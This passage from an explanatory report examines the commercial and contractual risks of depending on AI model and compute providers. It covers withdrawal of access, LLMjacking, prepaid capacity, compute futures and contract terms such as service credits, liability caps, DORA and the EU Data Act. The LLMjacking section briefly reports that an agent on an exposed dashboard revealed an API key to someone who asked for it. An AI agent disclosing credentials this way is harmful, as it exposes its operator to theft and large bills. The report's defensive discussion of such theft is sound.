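days of work. If the insurer lost its model for 19 days without warning and took two days to switch, it would lose 4.9 days of work. Cutting the switch to an hour would reduce that to 3.2 days, and improving the backup to 95% would reduce it to 2.9. In a three-hour outage a two-day switch would be useless and speed would matter most, so a customer that has tested only its failover between hosts knows little about how it would cope with a withdrawal.

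The auditor should record how much warning each party that can cut access must give, and to whom. Model retirement is the mildest case if the developer or host publishes the date in advance. Under the statute that the appeals court applied, the government normally has to warn the supplier and hear its reply before deciding, but it can delay this when there is an urgent national security need, as it did with Anthropic. The supplier's customers don't get that notice, and a supplier can't pass on more warning than it receives. For government orders and safety filters, it is safest to set n to zero.

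### Running an open-weight model in-house

Nobody else can switch off a model that a company runs on its own machines, so self-hosting is the most complete remedy, though usually an expensive one. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the price Kettleby charged in its first year, keeping a server with eight GPUs ready costs about $175,000 a year. Suppose the insurer's assistant does $50,000 worth of work a day. With no other backup, a 19-day withdrawal would cost $950,000, so the server would pay for itself if the yearly chance of such a withdrawal were above about 18%. With the commercial backup, the loss would be only about $243,000, and the chance would have to exceed 72%. Both thresholds make self-hosting look better than it is, because they assume that the open model does all the work as well as the original.

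A company with its own data centres and models might still rely on an outside provider. Meta has both, yet it reportedly chose Google's Gemini over its own Llama models because Gemini performed better. A company that hosts its own model also takes on the risk of hosting errors, such as faulty chat templates, and has to find them itself.

The cost is much easier to justify for a rare, urgent job like Hugging Face's. Renting the same server for one day would cost $480, if one were available, and the company can store the model on disk until then. Hugging Face advises companies to choose and vet such a model before an incident. A smaller firm may have no suitable machines, as one reader commented under the disclosure. Another replied that four NVIDIA Spark desktop computers would run GLM-5.2. A firm could test that setup before an emergency.

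Self-hosting gives no protection against a legal ban. If the Pentagon prohibited an open-weight model, its contractors would have to stop using it on defence work. GLM-5.2 comes from a Chinese company, and the BBC notes that the US government normally reserves the supply-chain label for companies from countries it sees as a threat. A defence contractor that keeps GLM-5.2 for emergencies should therefore also vet an American open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

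## Settlement: paying for compute and receiving it

*Settlement risk* is the risk that one side of an exchange performs its obligations and the other does not. The best-known example is the failure of Herstatt Bank in 1974. A customer that pays for a year of compute in advance takes this risk. If it loses access, it has to recover its money, perhaps from a company that no longer has it, while a customer that pays monthly can stop paying.

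On 26 June 1974, German regulators closed Herstatt, a private bank in Cologne that traded currencies, at the end of the local business day. Some of its trading partners had already paid it Deutschmarks in Germany and expected dollars in New York, where it was still morning. Herstatt's bank in New York stopped making payments, so those partners received no dollars. Bankers still call the risk of paying one side of a currency trade without receiving the other Herstatt risk. Since 2002 a specialised bank called CLS has dealt with much of it by settling both sides of a trade together, so neither party pays unless the other does.

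Settlement risk applies to computing only by analogy. Strictly, it covers the hours or days in which two parties complete a trade, and a banker would probably describe prepaying for a year of computing as credit risk. CLS can also take in both currencies and release them together, but nobody can hold computing this way because unused chip time is lost. There is therefore always some time gap between payment and service, and for AI models it arises in four main places.

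| Where payment and delivery separate | What has already happened | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity bought in advance | The buyer has paid | The buyer |
| Metered tokens | The host has run the model and reports the quantity | The buyer, if the count is too high |
| Stolen credentials | The host has run the model for a thief | Usually the customer |
| Cash collected by a platform | The developer has supplied the model and the customer may have paid | The developer |

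### Capacity that arrives late

A GPU cloud has to buy chips and lease a building before it earns anything, so it asks large customers to commit early. Examining CoreWeave's finances, Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *What Is the Point of the Neoclouds?*, describes a customer who has a fixed price and pays part of it in advance. ("Neocloud" is the trade's word for a specialist GPU cloud.)

Large orders rarely arrive all at once. The contract usually has a *ramp schedule*, a list of dates by which the host must have each block of machines running. For a 10,000-chip order, the host might promise 2,000 chips in January, 6,000 by March and all 10,000 by May. If payments follow the calendar, the buyer pays for the March block in March even if the host hasn't delivered it. Tying payments to delivery gives the host a reason to deliver quickly.

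The buyer then runs an *acceptance test* to check whether a block has been delivered. Its engineers count the chips, run them at full load for several days to weed out faulty ones, measure the network between machines and try a real training job. The network test matters because a large training job uses thousands of chips together. A hall with a bad network may be almost useless for training even if 95% of its chips work.

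CoreWeave had a delay of this kind in 2025. In November its chief executive, Mike Intrator, blamed a single outside data-centre provider for a third-quarter setback. The company forecast revenue of $5.05 billion to $5.15 billion for the year, below the $5.29 billion analysts had expected, and its shares fell 16% in a day, according to MEXC's *CoreWeave menolak untuk menyalahkan Core Scientific atas keterlambatan kapasitas AI*, which relays CNBC's reporting. Intrator said at one point that only one of CoreWeave's 41 data centres was affected, while the finance chief spoke of one provider, which could mean several sites. CNBC's Jim Cramer mentioned sites in Texas, Oklahoma and North Carolina, all linked to Core Scientific, which CoreWeave had tried to buy. Intrator wouldn't confirm the provider's name.

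Intrator also told analysts that the delay wouldn't stop CoreWeave from earning the full value of its signed contracts. That may be true, but a customer who planned to train a model in October has still lost that time. It is unclear which customers were waiting, or how much they had paid in advance. The late provider was the customers' fourth party, so they probably had no contract with it.

Delays like this may be common. In July 2026, Patrizio reported in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* that as much as half of the data-centre capacity due that year could be late.

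### Tokens the buyer cannot count

With metered use the service arrives at once, and the doubt is about how much of it there was. The host counts the tokens and sends the bill. Suppose the insurer with the claims assistant makes a million requests in a month. Each sends 3,000 tokens and gets back 400 visible ones, and the model also writes 1,200 tokens of hidden reasoning. At invented prices of $5 per million tokens sent and $25 per million generated, the bill looks like this:

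| Part of the bill | Tokens | Charge | Can the insurer count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 3.0 billion | $15,000 | Mostly |
| Visible replies | 0.4 billion | $10,000 | Yes |
| Hidden reasoning | 1.2 billion | $30,000 | No |

The insurer has to take the host's word for 55% of the bill. If the host overstated the amount of reasoning by 10%, the insurer would pay an extra $3,000 a month and probably attribute the increase to harder claims. The tests for overbilling described earlier could catch some of this overstatement, but they need the host's cooperation.

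The host and the customer can also disagree about a bill in good faith. The host may add its own instructions and markers to each request and count them as text sent. It may charge less for text it has kept from an earlier request, but only the host knows whether it still had that text. If a connection breaks halfway through an answer, the host has done work that the customer never received, and they may disagree about who should pay for it. Rented chips are easier to meter, because the customer's engineers can record for themselves when each machine was working.

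### Charges run up by thieves

In *LLMjacking*, criminals steal an API key or a cloud login and run AI models at the victim's expense. The security firm Sysdig coined the term in May 2024. Investigators at Google and its security business Mandiant described the trade in a report published on 2 November 2026. Some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a single day, and at some organisations total charges reached $1 million before the thieves lost access, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026).

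Much of the access goes to resellers. One, Jet Night, sells unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, so Google's investigators think Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys. A thief supplying Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges, or roughly $125,000 an hour.

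The host normally charges the victim for calls made with a stolen key because it treats them as ordinary use, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026). There is a case for this rule, since the customer chooses where to keep its keys, the calls look genuine, and the host has used computing power to answer them. If hosts always forgave such bills, customers would have less reason to guard their keys, and some would falsely claim theft.

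But the host is often better placed to stop the loss, because it sets the default spending limits and sees the spike as it happens, while a customer may first learn of it from an invoice. Writing off the charges also probably costs the host less than paying them costs the victim, since list prices usually include a profit.

The rule looks harshest in the cases behind TechRadar's *'$15K bill destroyed a solo developer’s startup'*. Developers had put Google keys for services such as Maps in public web pages, as Google's guidance told them to. The keys later turned out to work for Gemini too, and thieves used them. Because the customers had followed the host's instructions, the host has the weaker claim to payment.

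Not every victim pays in full. Someone got an API key from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, by asking an agent on an exposed dashboard to reveal it, and then used the key for about three weeks. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports METR's estimate that the credits would have been worth about $600,000. It is unclear who, if anyone, bore that cost. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit-card use to $50, but there seems to be no similar rule for API keys, so who pays depends on the contract and the host's goodwill.

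A hard spending cap is the cheapest protection. At Jet Night's rate, a cap of $5,000 a day would have cut the thief off in under three minutes. It would also have cut off the victim's own programs, so each program should have its own key and cap. An alert without a cap is weaker, since somebody has to read it, and thieves can test a key with requests too small to trigger it. The person who can raise the cap shouldn't use the same account as the programs, because intruders look for more privileges once inside. One group created a hidden account and disguised it as an internal tool for reducing bills.

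### Cash that stops at the platform

At the fourth point, the seller waits to be paid. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud marketplace, the cloud provider collects the money and passes it on to Anthropic. At the end of 2025 customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Reuters reports that cloud platforms were responsible for collecting 60% of it, up from 42% a year earlier. That 60% is about $545 million for a service customers had already used. Anthropic contracts directly with these customers, but it warned investors that disputes or delays at the platforms could still hurt its cash flow.

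Subscriptions can explain most of the gap between the 60% and the 47% of revenue that came through Amazon and Google that year, so the gap need not mean that the platforms pay slowly. Anthropic earned $789 million from subscriptions, and subscribers mostly pay in advance, so they owe little at any given date. Without subscriptions, the two clouds' share of sales was about 57%, assuming that everything sold through them was billed by use.

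Some of the $545 million will also go to the platforms as fees, because Anthropic counts the customer's full price as revenue and the platform's cut as a cost. At the 2025 average of 16 cents per dollar, the fees would be about $87 million.

Amazon and Google are very unlikely to go bankrupt, so the realistic danger for Anthropic is a dispute in which one of them withholds payment. Anthropic also pays both companies for computing, so it might have some leverage if it tried to withhold its own payments. It isn't public whether the contracts allow either side to withhold payment.

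A small reseller poses something much closer to Herstatt risk. If a customer pays the reseller on Monday and the reseller fails on Tuesday, the developer has supplied the model and the customer has paid, but the cash belongs to neither. If the reseller was collecting on the developer's behalf, the developer usually bears the loss. If the reseller was buying and reselling in its own name, the developer is one of its creditors and may cut off the service even though the customer has paid.

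### A $120 million prepayment

Prepayment can produce much larger losses than the other three points. Suppose a developer pays a GPU cloud $120 million in advance for 12 months of capacity, or $10 million a month. Delivery starts three months late, and the provider fails at the end of month 5. These figures are invented.

| End of month | Paid so far | Delivered so far | Provider owes |
|---|---|---|---|
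| 0 | $120m | $0 | $120m |
| 3 | $120m | $0 | $120m |
| 4 | $120m | $10m | $110m |
| 5 | $120m | $20m | $100m |

If delivery had started on time, the provider would have owed $70 million when it failed, so the delay added $30 million to the buyer's exposure. Delay and failure are also likely to occur together, because a provider short of cash may fall behind on its building work before it collapses.

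The buyer now needs another provider for the ten months of computing it never received. If the market price has risen by 30%, those months cost $130 million, and the buyer will have spent $250 million on a year of computing that it expected to cost $120 million. It can claim the $100 million it prepaid for those months from the failed provider, but lenders with a legal claim on the chips get paid first. If the buyer eventually recovers 20% of its claim, its final loss is $110 million, of which $80 million is lost prepayment and $30 million is due to the higher price.

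That leaves out the lost time. To finish by the original date, the buyer has to fit ten months of work into seven, which means renting 43% more chips than planned. It may not find that many. SiliconANGLE reports that Compute Exchange, a marketplace where buyers ask for quotes on computing capacity, has been able to fill no more than about 40% of the volume requested.

### Closing the gap

The buyer could have lost much less with different payment terms. Under *milestone payments*, each payment is due when the buyer accepts a block of machines or a month of service. With *escrow*, the buyer pays a neutral third party, who releases the money in stages as the provider delivers.

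| Payment terms | Provider has received by end of month 5 | Value delivered | Provider owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in advance | $120m | $20m | $100m |
| $30m at signing, then $7.5m after each accepted month | $45m | $20m | $25m |
| $10m after each accepted month | $20m | $20m | $0 |
| $120m in escrow, $10m released per accepted month | $20m | $20m | $0 |

In the last case, the buyer gets the other $100 million back from escrow. The buyer still faces the $30 million price rise under all four sets of terms.

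Escrow keeps the provider from using the prepayment to buy the chips, so it has to borrow instead. Cape Fear Advisors puts the cost of CoreWeave's newest debt at about 9%. At that rate, borrowing the amount still in escrow, which averages $65 million over the year, would cost almost $6 million, or 5% of the contract price. Escrow saves $80 million in a failure like the one above, so if the provider passes on the borrowing cost, escrow is worth buying when the chance of such a failure is more than about 7%. Interest on the escrow account would lower that threshold. The chance is far smaller for a cloud like Amazon's, and escrow would probably be a waste of money there. Escrow is more likely to be worthwhile with a new GPU cloud that has one big lender, though that provider will probably also pay more than 9% to borrow.

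An escrow agent needs evidence, usually the signed acceptance test, before releasing any money, so a dispute over one test could freeze funds that a struggling provider needs to stay in business.

Independent metering means that someone other than the seller measures usage. On rented machines, the customer can run its own monitoring program to record how many hours each chip was usable. To count tokens, it can send every request through a *gateway*, a program that logs the request and counts the visible text but has no access to the hidden reasoning. The gateway holds the customer's keys, which makes it a target too. In one of the cases Google's investigators described, the attacker exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, a widely used gateway.

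*Reconciliation* is the routine comparison of two parties' records, as when a company checks its books against its bank statement. The insurer's log should show about 33,000 requests a day. If the host's usage page shows 61,000, then 28,000 requests have no match, and either the host has miscounted or somebody else has the key. The insurer can replace the key without knowing which. If the insurer checked only its monthly invoices, a theft of $100,000 a day that started just after one invoice could cost $3 million before the next arrived. A daily check would catch it after a day or so.

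Developers who sell through a platform need the same check on their income, but it isn't always available. On Foundry, Anthropic can compare its own usage figures with what Microsoft pays. On Bedrock, Anthropic can't see the logs, so it would probably need an auditor to check AWS's figures.

### Whether compute futures deliver any compute

None of these remedies deals with the $30 million price rise. Several exchanges want to sell futures that protect against changes in the price of computing. A futures contract fixes a price today for something in a later month. It can end in *physical settlement*, where the seller delivers the goods, or *cash settlement*, where one side pays the other the difference between the agreed price and the market price.

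The planned compute futures that are furthest along would settle in cash. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) describes contracts of 730 GPU-hours each (one chip running for an average month), for up to 36 months ahead. They track two indices of rental prices, one for NVIDIA's H100 chip and one for its B200, compiled by the startup Silicon Data. According to Chmiel's *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* (2026), the rival exchange group ICE also plans cash-settled contracts, based on an index that adjusts capacity for energy use.

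Such a contract would have been an awkward remedy for the buyer in the example, because a company that already has a fixed price has nothing to hedge unless its provider fails. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the buyer's $10 million a month pays for 4 million hours, or about 5,480 CME contracts. If the index had risen to $3.25, futures held at $2.50 for the ten missing months would have paid the full $30 million, but they would not have covered the lost prepayment or supplied any chips. If the provider had survived and market prices had fallen by 30%, the buyer would have lost $30 million on the futures while still locked into its old price.

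Renting month by month nearly removes the prepayment risk but leaves the price uncertain. Futures suit a buyer who rents this way, so they could make prepayment less necessary, provided the index follows the price the buyer actually pays. Chmiel notes that an index of H100 or B200 prices from other places may not fully protect a company renting H200 chips in one region. If the index in the example had risen only to $3.00, the futures would have paid $20 million of the $30 million.

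The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these markets, expects most compute contracts to settle in cash at first because delivering the computing itself is hard. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) also raises concerns that most prices come from private deals and that a few large providers could move an index by changing their posted rates. It mentions that contracts could also cover inference tokens, which would introduce the metering problem.

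Cash settlement makes the index more important. In a market such as oil, the possibility of delivery keeps futures prices close to the real price, because a trader can buy oil, store it and deliver it if the futures price gets too high. Nobody can store chip-hours, and a cash-settled contract never ends in delivery, so a distorted index would lead to wrong payouts. Andrawes Bahou, who runs the startup Compute Desk, told the regulator that indices based on short-term rentals would probably attract manipulation, because trades are few and moving the price is cheap. Bahou has a commercial interest in this argument, since his company sells competing indices. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia, makes a similar point about linked companies trading with each other to give an impression of demand.

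CME planned to start trading compute futures on 5 October 2026, but the regulator extended its review in September, and on 4 November CME agreed to a further 60 days. Trading can't begin before early 2027, according to 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026). The Block's *Crypto-style derivatives reach AI compute ahead of planned CME and ICE futures* (2026) reports that other products are already available, including event contracts on the prediction market Kalshi and offshore *perpetuals*, which follow an index and have no end date. Because perpetuals don't expire, they have no final month in which chips could be delivered.

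Architect Financial Technologies (2026) announced a network, built with Compute Desk, that would let a buyer exchange a futures position for actual GPU time. Providers would respond to each delivery request, and published tables would adjust the price for chip type, memory and location. The plan also awaits regulatory review. The two companies say the system would guarantee the integrity of delivery, but they do not say in the announcement who would pay if a provider accepted a request and then failed to deliver.

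For now, a buyer who wants the machines themselves needs a reservation or a forward contract, which is a private agreement to supply capacity at a later date. Compute Exchange offers both, for GPUs and for tokens, and lets buyers resell capacity they no longer need. A forward contract depends on one provider's ability to deliver, so it too needs an acceptance test and staged payments.

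## What contracts can protect

Buyers get acceptance tests, staged payments and most other protections against a host's failures only if the contract includes them. Some clauses entitle the customer to payment after a failure. Others let the customer inspect the host, refuse a subcontractor or leave, which can prevent a loss if the customer acts in time. Large cloud providers publish standard terms for most customers and negotiate individual terms with the biggest.

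### Service levels and credits

The uptime target in a service-level agreement is usually a percentage of each month. If the host misses it, the customer gets a *service credit*, a discount on the bill.

Suppose a host promises 99.9% availability, which allows 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. The host manages only 99.0%, so the service is down for 7.2 hours. The customer's bill is $10 million, and the outage costs the customer $20 million in lost business. The contract sets the credit at 10% of the bill, or $1 million, so the customer bears the other $19 million.

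The credit is based on the price of the service, even though the customer's loss depends on what it was using the service for. The host can argue that the credit was generous because it was ten times the $100,000 price of 7.2 hours of service, but even a refund of the whole bill would have covered only half the loss.

A host could in principle sell fuller cover. If a month like this happened once every four years, an extra $417,000 a month, about 4% of the bill, would fund a $20 million payout. But insurers normally rely on customers having losses at different times, and a cloud outage hits many customers at once. A hundred customers like this one would together claim $2 billion for the same 7.2 hours.

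Availability targets typically count requests that return an error as downtime, so a wrong answer that arrives on time counts as a success. Most of the bad replies Claude gave in August 2025 would probably have counted as successes. Averaging over a longer period also allows longer outages. An outage of 7.2 hours breaks a monthly target of 99.9% but not a yearly one, which allows nearly 8.8 hours. Hosts often set a deadline for claiming credits and apply them only to later bills, so the credits are worth little to a customer who is leaving.

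A customer with enough leverage can add a target for correctness to the contract. The two sides agree on a set of tests, a trusted copy of the model to compare against, and an allowed margin. Any day the host's results fall outside the margin counts as downtime.

### Liability caps and exclusive remedies

The customer in the example might try to sue for the remaining $19 million, but three common clauses could limit or block the claim. An *exclusive remedy* clause makes the credit the only compensation for an outage. Another clause excludes indirect losses, which often include lost profits. A *liability cap* limits the total the host can owe, often to the fees for the previous 12 months.

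Here the cap would be $120 million, so it wouldn't limit a $20 million claim. The exclusive remedy clause blocks the claim, so a customer that negotiates a higher cap without changing that clause gains no further protection against outage losses.

The liability cap matters more when weights are stolen. The developer in the Kettleby example would have paid the GPU cloud $44 million a year to hold a model that cost $1 billion to train. A cap of one year's fees would cover 4.4% of the training cost. Some customers negotiate a special cap of three years' fees for security breaches, which would cover 13%. Kettleby had $70 million in the bank in its second year and lenders waiting to be repaid, so it couldn't have paid the higher amount. A developer that wants a high cap from a small host should also require it to carry insurance, and check that the policy covers the value of a stolen model.

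Hosts have a good reason to insist on liability caps. Without a cap, a sensible host that had to risk $1 billion to earn $44 million would refuse the work or charge far more for it. But the cap shouldn't protect a host that steals. Many legal systems won't enforce a cap on liability for deliberate wrongdoing, and a developer worried about theft ordered by the host's executives can write that exception into the contract.

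### Security duties and notice of incidents

Many contracts require the host to take "reasonable" or "appropriate" security measures. This wording covers threats that nobody foresaw at signing, but it is hard to enforce. Kettleby might argue that letting 31 of its 90 staff open the key vault was reasonable for a company that works round the clock, and a court would need experts to decide.

Specific duties are easier to check. For weights, the contract could name who holds the keys, require two people for every access, set an outbound data limit and forbid any conversion of the model that isn't in the custody record. It should also limit what the host may do with the model, since a competing host could learn a lot by testing the weights without copying them elsewhere. The contract can apply these duties to the host's employees, executives and contractors alike, which would settle who counts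 as an insider at that host.

Specific lists go out of date, so a developer probably needs both the list and the general duty.

A notice clause sets how fast the host must report a breach, and its weak point is usually the event that starts the deadline. If the deadline runs from when the host confirms that data was lost, a slow investigation delays the report. Fireworks took 15 days to confirm what Notion had lost, and could have met a 72-hour deadline that ran from confirmation. A better trigger is reasonable suspicion that someone has reached a system that holds the customer's data, or a credential for that system. The host then sends a short warning within, say, 24 hours and adds details as it learns them.

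The value of a warning depends on the technical controls. Without an outbound limit, the thief in the earlier example would have the whole model in 27 minutes, long before a 24-hour notice. With the limit, the thief would have about 2% of the file after a day, and the developer could still stop the rest.

### Subcontractors and audit rights

The usual clause on subcontractors requires the host to publish a list of them and announce changes, and gives the customer some weeks to object. A large host won't let one customer veto a supplier that serves thousands of others, so if an objection isn't resolved, the customer often has only the right to end the contract. A clause requiring the customer's prior approval gives stronger protection, and is more realistic when a developer rents a whole building.

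These lists often come from data protection law and name only companies that process personal data. Model weights aren't normally personal data, so the contractor who takes away Kettleby's old disks might never appear on one. The developer needs a different definition that covers anyone who can touch the machines, hold a key or run software where the weights are. The host should also pass the same duties on to each subcontractor and stay liable for its failures, because the developer can't sue a company it has no contract with.

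An audit clause states who may inspect the host, how often, with how much notice and at whose cost. Hosts with many tenants prefer to provide an accountant's report instead, which is reasonable because inspectors in a shared hall might see other customers' systems. Even where the host accepts visits, a right to inspect is weak on its own, so the clause should also require the host to fix serious findings by a deadline and let the customer end the contract if it doesn't.

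### Return and certified deletion

At the end of a contract, the host normally has to return the customer's files and then delete them. How long it should keep the files before deleting them depends on the customer. A developer has other copies of its model and wants the host to delete its copy at once. A company that fine-tuned a model at an inference provider may have its only copy there, so it wants weeks to download the model and check that it runs before approving the deletion.

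Standard deletion clauses often let a host keep backups until they expire, along with anything the law requires it to retain. For weights, the developer can ask for a shorter list of exceptions and a certificate signed by a named officer. The certificate should cover every copy in the custody record and come with the key logs.

A false deletion certificate gives the developer a stronger claim against the host. But a failed host may have no staff left to delete anything or sign a certificate, which is another reason for a developer to hold its own encryption keys.

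### Termination

Most contracts let a customer terminate *for cause*, meaning after a serious breach that the host hasn't fixed within a set time. This works better for late deliveries than for leaked weights. Once someone has copied a model, the host can fix the vulnerability but can't undo the loss, and the two sides may argue over whether the breach has been fixed. The contract should therefore list unauthorised copying as grounds for immediate termination.

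US bankruptcy law generally prevents a customer from ending a contract merely because the host has filed for bankruptcy. A termination right therefore works better if an earlier event triggers it, such as a missed loan payment or a cash balance below three months' running costs.

Some of the largest customers have few ways to exit their contracts. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with AWS through April 2036 and pay the difference if it uses less, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. It can cancel only for a material breach by Amazon. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) relays a report that Anthropic's contracts with Google and Microsoft are mostly similar. Under terms like these, Anthropic could move its spending elsewhere after a serious security failure only if the contract's definition of a material breach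 covered that failure.

Termination *for convenience* needs no reason. The best-known example in AI hosting is Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX, xAI's owner, for the Colossus data centres.

### The SpaceX agreement

SpaceX disclosed the terms of its computing deal with Anthropic on 20 May 2026, in the papers for its share sale. In the passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June. Either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice, so they did not guarantee the total reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

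The terms have since changed twice in public filings.

| Filing | Payment | When either side can give 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, 20 May 2026 | $1.25bn a month through May 2029 | No initial period mentioned |
| SpaceX, June 2026 | The same, for about 325,000 GPUs | After the first three months |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Up to $120.5bn into 2029, about $3.1bn a month at full delivery | From January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |

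Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, gave a slightly different account on 28 May. NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026) reports that he called the deal a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice after that, and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. The three months in the June filing plus 90 days' notice also come to about 180 days, so Musk may have counted the notice period twice.

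Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November kept the October terms. The two agreements could end between April and June 2027, depending on exact dates that aren't public. If Anthropic gave notice on both at the first opportunity, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December 2026 onwards (seven months at $3.1 billion). Anthropic is firmly committed to only a small part of the $120.5 billion headline figure for SpaceX, but to all of the $110 billion for Amazon.

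The clause lets Anthropic leave without proving in court that SpaceX broke the contract, for example if prices fall or it loses confidence in the site's security. In return, Anthropic could lose a very large block of computing in 90 days. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the June version of its filing, gives an industry benchmark of about two years to bring a new 100-megawatt data centre online. SpaceX's own record for the first cluster at a site is 91 days. Anthropic couldn't build a replacement in time, so it would have to rent one or take chips away from its own research.

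SpaceX can take the machines back for its own models, and its filing lists this as an advantage of the arrangement. Musk promised "a reasonable off-ramp" in a public post, which is weaker protection than a contract term, and added that SpaceX might need the capacity back if computing became very scarce. SpaceX risks losing income, since a customer it calls Customer B supplied 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* relays a Bloomberg report that this customer is Anthropic.

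The clause gives both sides the same right to leave, but the value of that right to each side depends on the market. When chips are scarce, SpaceX could easily find another use for them and Anthropic would struggle to replace them, so SpaceX can press for a higher price. In a glut, the positions reverse and Anthropic can press for a lower price.

The exit clause also helps keep the contract private. In May, the SEC's staff asked SpaceX whether it should file the agreements. SpaceX answered that it didn't depend on them substantially, because either side could leave on 90 days' notice and it could easily find other users for the capacity (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). Anthropic's filing came with 33 exhibits, but *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists no computing agreement with SpaceX among them and reports that large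 parts of the commercial agreements are blacked out. SpaceX states in its filing that the customer keeps ownership of its models, but the terms on who may enter the halls, how fast SpaceX must report a breach and how it must delete the weights aren't public.

Nobody has reported a notice of cancellation. An unconfirmed summary of an analyst meeting, which circulated in November, said the deal wouldn't run past mid-2027, according to Infobae. A week later, IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* reports, Musk said Anthropic was "extremely likely" to keep renting and might want another 10 gigawatts, but neither his statement nor the summary is binding.

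Google also rents computing from SpaceX, for $920 million a month, and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027 (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). If delivery is late, Google may, after a month's grace, terminate the contract or take fewer chips at a reduced fee, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. Taking fewer chips suits a buyer who still needs whatever has arrived. It is unclear whether Anthropic has the same right.

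### What DORA requires of financial firms

Article 30 of DORA, the EU law under which supervisors list critical providers, also sets minimum terms for financial firms' technology contracts (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554*, 2022). The parties must put the whole contract, including the service levels, in one written document. It must describe every service and state whether the provider may subcontract work that supports a critical function, according to Advisera's copy of the text, *Article 30*.

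Bastion's *DORA Contractual Requirements*, a compliance vendor's guide, lists unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit among the additional terms that contracts for critical or important functions need. But the regulation lets the parties agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect the provider's other clients.

DORA's authors had banks' data and services in mind, but a developer could adapt most of the list to weights.

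| What DORA requires the contract to cover | What a developer could add for weights |
|---|---|
| Where the provider works and stores data, with advance notice of a move | Each hall, and each converted copy of the model |
| Whether and how the provider may subcontract | Anyone who handles the hardware or disks |
| Precise performance targets, for critical functions | Correct outputs as well as uptime |
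| Help during an incident, free or at a price agreed beforehand | Keeping logs and disks intact for investigators |
| Access to data, and its return, if the provider fails | The developer's right to withdraw keys at once |
| Access, inspection and audit, for critical functions | Attempts to extract dummy weights |
| A transition period on exit, for critical functions | Service until a new site has passed its acceptance test |

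The public terms of the SpaceX agreement don't include a transition period. Under DORA, the provider of a critical function must keep serving the customer long enough for it to move, while SpaceX's customer has a fixed 90 days regardless of market conditions.

DORA also gives financial firms more leverage over cloud providers. A large provider would probably refuse a single insurer that asked for audit rights. But every financial firm in the EU must have these rights, so a provider that refused would lose the whole sector, and it is easier to write one standard addendum for everyone. A developer renting machines in Tennessee has no similar law to support its request.

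A firm can have the required clause and still be unable to use it. A small insurer, for example, may hold unrestricted audit rights over a cloud provider but have nobody who knows what to look for.

### Switching under the EU Data Act

The EU Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, gives customers in the EU a right to switch cloud providers. According to Goodwin's *Navigating the EU Data Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, the Act broadly covers on-demand computing, including rented infrastructure, managed platforms and some software services. It could also cover a hosted model, depending on how the service works.

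A customer that wants to leave goes through these steps:

1. It gives notice, and the contract can't require more than two months.
2. The provider helps it move during a transition period, normally of at most 30 days, and keeps the service running.
3. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, the provider has to say so within 14 working days, justify it and propose another period of up to seven months. The customer may extend the transition once, for as long as it considers appropriate.
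4. After the transition, the customer has at least 30 days to retrieve its data, and the provider then erases it.

The text of steps 3 and 4 appears on the websites of DATUREX, a data protection firm, and Hannes Snellman, a law firm. The contract also has to specify every category of data and "digital assets" that the customer can take away. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, describes digital assets as essentially the content and intellectual property that the customer uploaded. That description clearly covers model weights the customer uploaded. It less clearly covers weights that an inference provider produced by fine-tuning on the customer's data, so the customer should have the contract name them.

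A customer that uses Claude or another closed model through a cloud can take less with it when it switches providers. It can export its prompts, files and logs, but the model belongs to the developer, and the Act doesn't oblige the developer to offer it on the new cloud. The customer would also still bear the cost of rebuilding its application around a different model.

The Act doesn't ban fixed terms or early termination fees. Deloitte Legal says providers may charge "proportionate early termination penalties", but according to Goodwin, it is an open question which fees are proportionate. Suppose a customer signs for three years at $1 million a year, a 20% discount from $1.25 million, and leaves after the first. Reclaiming the $250,000 discount looks fairly easy to defend. Charging the remaining $2 million would make the right to switch almost worthless, so a regulator would probably challenge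 that kind of fee first.

The Data Act's normal timetable of two months plus 30 days is about as long as the SpaceX notice period. But the Act's rights belong to the customer, who chooses when to leave and can extend the move. They do little for a customer whose host wants to end the contract. A DORA-style transition clause would help in that case.

### How much a contract is worth after a theft

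No contract clause can recover copied weights. A court can order a known company to stop using a stolen model and delete it, but such an order won't work on a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service. A contract also binds only the parties who signed it, so people harmed by whoever now runs the model can't claim under it.

Compensation depends on discovering the theft, proving which host it came from, and finding a host that can pay. If d is the chance of discovery, a the chance of proving the source, L the loss, C the cap and M the money the host has, the developer can expect about

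E = d × a × (the smallest of L, C and M)

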